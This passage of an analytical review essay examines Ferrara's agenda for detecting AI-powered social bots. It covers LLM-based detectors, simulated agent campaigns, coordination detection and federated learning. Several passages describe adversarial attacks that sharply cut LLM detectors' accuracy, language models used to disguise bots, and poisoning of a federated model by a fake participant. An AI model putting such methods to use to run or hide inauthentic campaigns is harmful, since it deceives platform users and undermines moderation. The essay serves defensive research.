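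This is good evidence that fine-tuning reduces the need for labeled data. It does not test Ferrara's hope about domain shift, because the 1,000 accounts came from the same collections as the test accounts. Both collections are older than ChatGPT, so their bots did not use it. When Feng and colleagues used language models to disguise the bots, the performance of existing detectors fell by up to 29.6%, while that of detectors built on language models declined less.

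Later results conflict on whether fine-tuning is necessary. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta et al., 2026) reports F1 scores for open models without fine-tuning of only 0.67 on TwiBot-20, 0.66 on the accounts from the Texas A&M trap and 0.52 on a collection from 2017. But *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, 2026) reports 91% accuracy for a small Llama model that had not been fine-tuned for the task. The model received the profile and all the available tweets of 2,000 TwiBot-20 accounts, half of them bots.

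That would match the fine-tuned ChatGPT, but the figure is unreliable. When Orenstein and Birman repeated the test about six months later, Llama's accuracy was 85%, and Gemma, another model, had fallen from 89% to 79%. They suggest that updates to the models may be the cause. They ran the models on their own computer with randomness turned off, so an unchanged model should have given the same answers. Their other figures may also be uncertain by several percentage points.

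### Bots that use language models

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, April 2026) is designed to detect bots that write with language models. It uses a fine-tuned version of GPT-2 to process the text in an account's profile. A second component handles numbers, including follower counts and the scores that two LLM-text classifiers, one of them GLTR (2019), give to the account's tweets. The system also writes out the account's posts, reposts and replies as a string of letters and measures how far the string can be compressed, since repetitive behaviour compresses well. A small neural network combines all this to classify the account as a bot or a human.

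The team tested TRACE-Bot on two datasets. One contains the fox8 botnet and its human comparison accounts, and the other, BotSim-24, has 1,000 real users and 1,906 simulated bots. TRACE-Bot was 98.46% accurate on fox8, with seven mistakes in a test set of 456 accounts, and 97.50% accurate on BotSim-24. When trained with only a tenth of the labels, it still had an F1 score of 0.90 on fox8, which again supports Ferrara's point about labels.

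However, profile data alone also gave 98.46% on fox8, and it gave 99% on BotSim-24, where it beat the full system. Tweets alone gave 82% on fox8 and 80% on BotSim-24. So the high scores depend little on any trace that language models leave in tweets. They may partly reflect how the datasets were built. The fox8 bots all come from one botnet, and a detector that learned that botnet's habits could fail on the next one. Wang and colleagues trained and tested on each dataset separately, so their results cannot rule this out. They acknowledge that the system still needs tests on other bot types, platforms and languages.

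### Attacks on the detectors

A language model used to detect bots can itself be attacked. Orenstein and Birman found that deliberate attacks cut the accuracy of such detectors by up to 48%. Gemma's accuracy fell from 89% to about 47%, slightly worse than guessing. As a defence, the researchers had several models check each account for signs of tampering before the detector judged it.

With this defence, accuracy under attack was 86%. That figure should be compared with the averages for the two better models, which were 90% before the attacks and 73% after them, rather than with the worst case. Orenstein and Birman chose the parts of the defence by how well each had done in their earlier experiments with these attacks, so the defence might do worse against an operator who had studied it.

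The defended system still flagged 13% of humans as bots. Orenstein and Birman call this rate low and suitable for industrial use, but half of their sample was bots. Among 1,000 accounts with 150 bots, the system would catch about 128 bots and wrongly flag about 111 people. With only 50 bots, it would catch about 43 and wrongly flag about 124 people, so roughly three in four flags would be wrong. A platform could use these flags to choose accounts for closer review, but not to suspend accounts automatically.

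### Generative agents

Ferrara's second proposal is the most original part of the essay. It builds on *Generative Agents*, which had appeared only in April 2023. In that paper, Park, O'Brien and colleagues populated a small simulated town with 25 characters whose memories, plans and actions came from a language model.

Each agent has a record of its experiences, written in plain English with the time of each event. The record soon grows too long for the model to use all at once, so at each step the program scores each memory for how recent it is, how important the model rated it, and how relevant it is to the present situation. It then gives the model the memories with the highest total scores.

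The agent also reflects two or three times a simulated day. The model looks at recent memories, generates questions that they could answer, and draws general conclusions. These conclusions go into the record as new memories, with pointers to the evidence, so later reflections can build on them. Park and colleagues give the example of Klaus, a student who must choose an acquaintance to spend an hour with. Without reflection, he picks Wolfgang, a neighbour he often passes but barely knows. When he can reflect, he concludes from his long hours of work that he cares deeply about research, and he picks Maria, who does too.

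The model plans by outlining the agent's day and then dividing it into smaller and smaller actions. It can revise the plan when something unexpected happens, such as a conversation, which then enters the record as another memory.

Ferrara wants to use such agents to train and test bot detectors. His first reason is that researchers control the agents and so already have the labels. But in a fully simulated network, the accounts labelled "human" are software too. A detector trained there could learn how agents with a hidden agenda differ from other agents, but its training data would include no real people. If researchers mix simulated bots with real people, as in BotSim-24, the detector may just learn the simulator's quirks. Ferrara does not say which arrangement he has in mind.

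He also argues that researchers can vary the scenario, which seems to me the best reason to simulate people, at least for testing. They could run the same election with 1% bots and then with 15%. They would know every account's role, so they could measure precision and recall exactly, whereas on a real platform nobody has a complete list of the bots to check against.

Finally, Ferrara suggests updating the agents to copy the latest patterns in bots' posts. This would keep the training data current, but someone has to find the new bots before the agents can copy them, so simulated data would lag behind real bots unless the designers guessed correctly what operators would do next.

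### A simulated campaign

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, October 2025), which Ferrara co-wrote, describes a simulation of this kind. Fifty agents, all run by the same Llama model, interacted on an imitation of Twitter. Ten were campaigners instructed to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election, and half of them sympathised with the campaign.

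The team varied how much the campaigners knew about one another. In one version they knew only their goal, and in another they also knew who their teammates were. In the third version, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and agreed on a joint strategy. The team ran each version three times, for 50 rounds each time. In the table, the first two measures would be 1 if two agents' posts or reshares matched completely.

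| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of reshares | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of campaigners' reshares that went to other campaigners | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |

Even campaigners who did not know their teammates wrote much more alike than ordinary agents did. This suggests that using a fluent language model is not enough to make an operator's accounts look independent, which is encouraging for coordination detection. But the comparison exaggerates the effect, because the campaigners were all told to promote one candidate and one hashtag, while the ordinary agents had individual profiles and belonged to two opposing camps. Real supporters of a candidate would be harder to distinguish from the campaigners, because they also repeat slogans and share one another's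 posts.

Orlando and colleagues put more weight on the finding that agents coordinated nearly as much when they only knew who their teammates were as when they planned together. However, the differences between the three versions are small, and each version was run only three times. The team acknowledges this limit, along with the small number of agents and the use of a single model, and plans to calibrate the agents with data from real campaigns.

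They did not train a detector on the simulated accounts. Doing so would require many more accounts, and each round took about an hour on their computers, so one run of 50 agents took about two days. The accounts would not need separate labeling, but simulating 1,000 of them, as many as Feng and colleagues used for fine-tuning, would take 20 runs and about 1,000 hours.

### From simulated bots to real ones

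The closest tests of Ferrara's idea use generated posts rather than full agents with memory and planning. In the most encouraging test, by Trokhymovych and colleagues, the detectors also beat older methods on posts from the real fox8 botnet. The results depended on how the training data was generated, and data made by rephrasing existing posts transferred poorly.

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a weaker result in *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework*. They trained a bot and a detector against each other, then tested the detector on two collections of real accounts that it had not seen. Its accuracy was 44% on one collection and 53% on the other, compared with 37% and 50% for a detector trained only on the original data. The generated posts helped, but the detector was still only about as accurate as random guessing. Both collections are older than ChatGPT,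 so part of the problem may be that the simulated bots imitated a different kind of bot.

Other teams use simulated bots to test detectors. In *BotSim*, the source of the BotSim-24 data, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) found that methods that worked on older datasets did worse on their simulated bots. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a botnet with more lifelike social connections, and detectors trained on real Twitter accounts did much worse on it.

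Both teams conclude that existing detectors are not ready for such bots. They may be right, but the drop in performance could also be due to domain shift, since simulated bots can differ from real ones. The TRACE-Bot results give some reason to suspect this for BotSim-24, because a detector trained on some of the simulation's bots could easily recognise others from their profiles. To find out, researchers would need to test detectors on real bots that use language models, but there is little public data on these besides fox8.

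### Who else could use a simulator

A simulator realistic enough to train a good detector could also help an operator design bots that evade it. Ferrara warns that malicious actors could use the same models to make more elusive bots. He calls for "proper safeguards to prevent misuse", but does not say what these should be. He then asks researchers to share their detection methods, algorithms and data sources openly, which could make misuse easier.

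Researchers have since mostly chosen to be open about their work. Orlando and colleagues released their code and an interactive dashboard. They argue that the study involved only simulated agents and describes general patterns, not instructions for a real campaign. Bu and colleagues argue that their botnet's success at evading detectors is a contribution because it exposes weaknesses that defenders can fix.

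It is hard to know how much this helps operators. They can already learn from seeing which of their accounts the platforms remove. Outside researchers have no such feedback, so they need simulations more. But a ready-made simulator would let an operator experiment without losing any accounts. One possible safeguard is to publish the simulated accounts, which are enough to train a detector, and share the simulator only with vetted researchers. This would make it harder for others to check the work, and a determined operator could still build a simulator from the published description.

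## The research agenda and what became of it

Ferrara closes the essay with seven directions for research:

- human-AI collaboration: experts guide and correct a detector, which handles the volume of data;
- cross-platform detection: datasets and methods that work on more than one social network;
- change over time: following how bots alter their behaviour, where most detectors judge a single snapshot;
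- counterfactual reasoning: comparing what a bot and a person would each do in a given situation;
- low-resource languages: finding bots in languages with little training data;
- multimodal detection: combining text with images, audio and video;
- privacy preservation: detecting bots without exposing users' data.

In the paper's abstract, Ferrara stresses generative agents, cross-platform coordination, low-resource languages and federated learning, in which organisations train a model together without sharing their raw data. He has since co-written several studies on cross-platform coordination.

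### How coordination detection works

Coordination detection looks for accounts whose actions are too alike to be independent. It suits the problem Ferrara describes because it can work without judging who or what wrote a post. A researcher records which accounts shared which items, such as links, hashtags or other people's posts, and computes how similar each pair of accounts is, usually with cosine similarity. If nobody shared an item twice, cosine similarity is the number of items two accounts have in common, divided by the square root of the product of their totals. Two accounts that each reshared three posts, two of them in common, score 2 ÷ √(3 × 3) ≈ 0.67. The researcher then drops the connections between pairs with low scores and looks for clusters among the accounts still connected.

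Most versions give rare items more weight, since two people who share the same viral video may have no other connection. Suppose a rare post counts three times as much as a popular one. The similarity rises to 0.95 if the two posts in common are rare and the others popular, and falls to 0.18 if the two in common are popular and the others rare.

### The 2024 US election

Ferrara's group used this method twice on the 2024 presidential race. In *Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations*, Minici, Cinus and colleagues (2024) collected 17.8 million posts on X (formerly Twitter) from May to July and compared accounts by the links they shared. They kept only accounts with very high eigenvector centrality, which measures how strongly an account is connected to other well-connected accounts. This left 34 accounts, all promoting conservative content.

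Manual checks support the result. Fifteen of the 34 accounts had the same misspelled phrase in their profiles ("clik on the link below"). The accounts promoted a YouTube channel and six mock news sites, four of which published identical articles. The method used neither the profiles nor the articles, so they are independent evidence, unlike the fox8 botnet's shared links. X had suspended eight of the accounts by 25 October.

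The campaign's reach is less clear. Minici and colleagues write that it gained considerable traction, citing more than 500 accounts that had shared the sites by 1 July. Those accounts are about 0.02% of the 2.7 million in the data, and some may belong to the campaign's own network, because the strict threshold could have missed them.

Cinus, Minici and Luceri (2024), in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, extended the search to Telegram and Facebook. They could compare a Telegram channel directly with an X account by the links each shared, because links work the same way on every platform. They compared wording only within each platform, because the formats differ too much. They flagged 233 Telegram channels (1.49% of those in the data), 764 X accounts (0.43%) and 25 Facebook accounts (0.41%). Most connections between platforms ran between Telegram and X. On Telegram,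 coordinated accounts were about 1% of the total but posted nearly half of the links to Russian state-affiliated media.

The Facebook result is much weaker. All 16 accounts that the wording comparison flagged were associated with The Young Turks, a left-leaning American media network. Cinus and colleagues report this, but still count the 16 among their 25 Facebook accounts engaged in "coordinated inauthentic activity". A media company can post the same text on several of its pages without pretending to be anyone else. Flagged Facebook accounts also had a higher median number of interactions than the others, 317 against 89, but this may just reflect the audience of an established media company.

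### Activists who act alike

Genuine activists cause the same difficulty, especially when a campaign asks them all to post on the same day. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that activists can be both coordinated and authentic, and that attempts to tell authentic from inauthentic coordination have had only limited success.

*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), by Elmas, Silva and colleagues including Ferrara, is a good test case. They analysed 4.5 million tweets, nearly all from the first ten weeks of the war in 2023, and found 11 coordinated groups totalling 541 accounts. One group pasted a call for de-escalation from a Quaker lobbying organisation. Another mostly reshared posts from the Ahmadiyya Muslim community, and a third asked for satellite internet for Gaza. The accounts in the Quaker group otherwise did little but retweet, so they may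 have been bots, but supporters who copied a ready-made post from a campaign page would look much the same in the data.

Elmas and colleagues answer the objection by treating coordination as a reason to look closer, then checking what each group spreads. They examined 191 posts that at least five members of a group had retweeted. Twelve were misleading, and all twelve came from three groups. Twelve is a minimum, because a researcher verified only the posts that a language model, GPT-5.2, had flagged, so any it missed are not counted. The count also omits a fourth group that spread one of the same claims by pasting it, because the sample included only retweeted posts.

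The extra check matters for moderation. If a platform removed the 30 accounts that most often retweeted the twelve misleading posts, it would eliminate 37% of those posts' retweets by coordinated accounts. Removing the 30 most active amplifiers of popular posts in general would eliminate far fewer, and none of the twelve posts would lose all its coordinated retweets. The drawback is that someone has to judge content again, which coordination detection had seemed to avoid. But they now judge whether a claim is true, which doesn't depend on how fluently it is written.

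### Coordination or coincidence

These methods also tend to find something whether or not anyone is coordinating. A researcher who keeps the most similar 0.001% of pairs, as Elmas and colleagues did, will have some pairs left even if everyone acted independently. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, therefore ask how surprising a group is. For each pair of accounts that acted on the same items, they estimate p, the probability that two independent accounts would act so close together in time. They turn this into a score, −ln p − 1, which averages 0 for independent accounts. If μ is the average score within a group of k coordinated accounts among n accounts, one standard test can detect the group when

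μ > √n ÷ (k − 1).

Among 10,000 accounts, the test can find a group of 101 only if its average score is above 1, and a group of 21 only if its average is above 5. A small operation on a large platform therefore has to be much more blatant to be detected. The formula describes very large networks and assumes that the scores of different pairs are independent, so real cases will deviate from it.

The answer also depends on what counts as chance. Two accounts may act at the same time because both owners are awake in the evening, or because a post has just gone viral. Iannucci and colleagues tried four definitions of chance on 26 known information operations, building a separate network for each kind of action, such as reposting or using a hashtag. The share of networks in the range where practical tests should succeed was 36% under the definition that allows for viral posts and 84% under the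 most permissive one, which treats almost any similarity in timing as suspicious.

Their search found a group denser than chance would produce in nearly every network, including many where it failed to find the operation, so a dense cluster is weak evidence by itself. Their best variant recovered operations better than earlier methods, with a median F1 score of 0.62 against 0.39, although both evaluations used some information from the correct answers.

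The study also complicates Ferrara's advice to combine methods. In theory, combining M independent signals of equal strength divides the detection threshold by √M. In the real operations, the pairs that Iannucci and colleagues could test overlapped in only 1.34 of seven kinds of action on average. No operation was easy to detect from a combination of actions unless it was already easy to detect from one kind alone. Different kinds of action can still reveal different accounts. In the election study by Cinus and colleagues, the groups found through links hardly overlapped with those found through wording.

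Comparison with ordinary accounts can overturn a finding. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) reported strategic coordination among thirteen states in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), again including Ferrara, re-examined such claims in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*. According to Iannucci and colleagues, Pantè's team found no statistical evidence of coordination between states once they included ordinary accounts as a control.

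Ferrara also wanted detectors built for one platform to work on others. This remains largely untested for detectors that learn from the type and timing of actions. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly evaluated these detectors on the same platform they were trained on.

### Languages with little data

For low-resource languages, Ferrara recommends transferring what a detector has learned in one language to another. He cites *Detecting Social Media Manipulation in Low-Resource Languages*, a 2023 study he wrote with Samar Haider and others. They trained a detector on accounts posting in English and applied it to accounts posting in Tagalog, a language of the Philippines. They represented the text in each language as numbers and learned a mapping between the two representations. The detector needed no examples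 of malicious accounts in Tagalog.

Researchers can also work around the shortage by generating examples, as Trokhymovych and colleagues did in 17 languages, but a detector's good results on generated messages do not show that it would catch real bots in each language. *TeleTwin* (2026), which simulates discussion on Telegram, still describes detectors of machine-written text as having limited reliability on short posts in several languages.

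Coordination detection may help more in languages other than English, because it can match reshares without translating them. In the war data of Elmas and colleagues, 93.5% of the tweets were in English and 0.04% in Hindi. The method still found a group of eight accounts that mainly reshared posts in Hindi, as well as an Indonesian group and one using Arabic and Urdu. Interpreting these groups was harder. Elmas and colleagues warn that their tools for measuring toxicity and emotion may be less accurate in these languages, and someone still has to check whether the claims are true.

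### Federated learning

Federated learning is meant to let platforms learn from one another's bots without handing over users' data. Each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own accounts and sends only the changes to a central server. The server averages them and returns the improved model, and the process repeats. In the standard method, each organisation counts in proportion to its data:

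w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … ) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … ),

where n₁ is the number of accounts the first organisation trained on, and w₁ is its value for one of the model's parameters. If one platform has 900 accounts and a value of 0.2, and another has 100 accounts and a value of 0.8, the shared value is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The result is close to the larger platform's value. This is reasonable if both face the same bots, but if the smaller platform has a different problem, the shared model may serve it badly.

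The server never sees the data, so it can't check the values participants send against it. If a bot operator joins as a third organisation, claims to have 1,000 accounts and sends a value of 0, the shared value drops from 0.26 to 0.13. An operator with several fake organisations could lower it further, and could choose values that make the model miss a particular botnet. The server can limit each participant's influence or reject unusual contributions, but an honest platform with unusual bots would also look suspicious.

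A group of large platforms would know its members, so fake organisations would be a bigger danger in an open network of small platforms. But even a trusted platform that has failed to notice a botnet may label those bots as human and train the shared model to do the same.

Federated learning is also poorly suited to the cross-platform work. It produces a better detector for each platform, but it does not by itself reveal that an account on X and a channel on Telegram share the same links. Cinus and colleagues could detect this because they had collected public data from both platforms in one place.

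The essay offers little evidence that federated learning works for detecting bots. Ferrara writes that Fung and colleagues (2020) and Nguyen and colleagues (2021) each proposed a federated method for detecting social bots. His bibliography lists the first work as *The limitations of federated learning in Sybil settings* (a "Sybil" is a fake participant), and he cites it earlier in the essay for the limitations of such techniques. The second is *Federated learning for Internet of things: A comprehensive survey*. Neither title suggests a bot detector, so his descriptions are worth checking against both works. His proposals for coordination detection have firmer support, since he cites a framework by Diogo Pacheco and colleagues that Elmas and colleagues still used in 2026.

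### Access to platform data

Nearly everything on the agenda requires data from platforms, but Ferrara says little about how researchers would get it. He treats changes to a platform's data service as something detectors must adapt to. When Twitter ended free access in 2023, Botometer could no longer score accounts from current activity, and its developers turned it into an archive of scores based on data from before June of that year.

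Researchers have since had to improvise to get data. For the 2024 election studies, Ferrara's group collected posts through X's public web interface. The Facebook data came from CrowdTangle, a tool Meta later shut down. Elmas and colleagues used a dataset supplied through a US defence research programme. Such sources can support a single study, but another team may be unable to repeat it or continue it with newer posts.

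Researchers also need to know which accounts the platforms have removed, because these are among the few labelled examples of real operations. Minici and colleagues rely on earlier tests of their method against verified operations on Twitter. Platforms once released such data fairly often. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, recalls that the Stanford Internet Observatory, where she worked, published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. She has an interest in defending that work, but an example she gives shows what outsiders can add. In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks, linked to China and Iran, that had targeted the US midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 84% had no likes.

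In August 2026, X announced that it had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, in what DiResta calls its first public takedown in years. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, including the effect of data centres on electricity prices. The size of the bot farm does not show how many people saw the posts, and a Chinese origin does not establish that the government directed the accounts. Outsiders lack the platform's access to login patterns and device information, but they can follow an operation across several platforms, so each can correct the other's mistakes.

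The EU's Digital Services Act now gives researchers a right to some of this information. It requires the largest platforms to give eligible researchers access to public data for studying risks such as election manipulation. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have also been able to apply through national regulators for data that is not public. Researchers may still not get the data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers the required access to public data.
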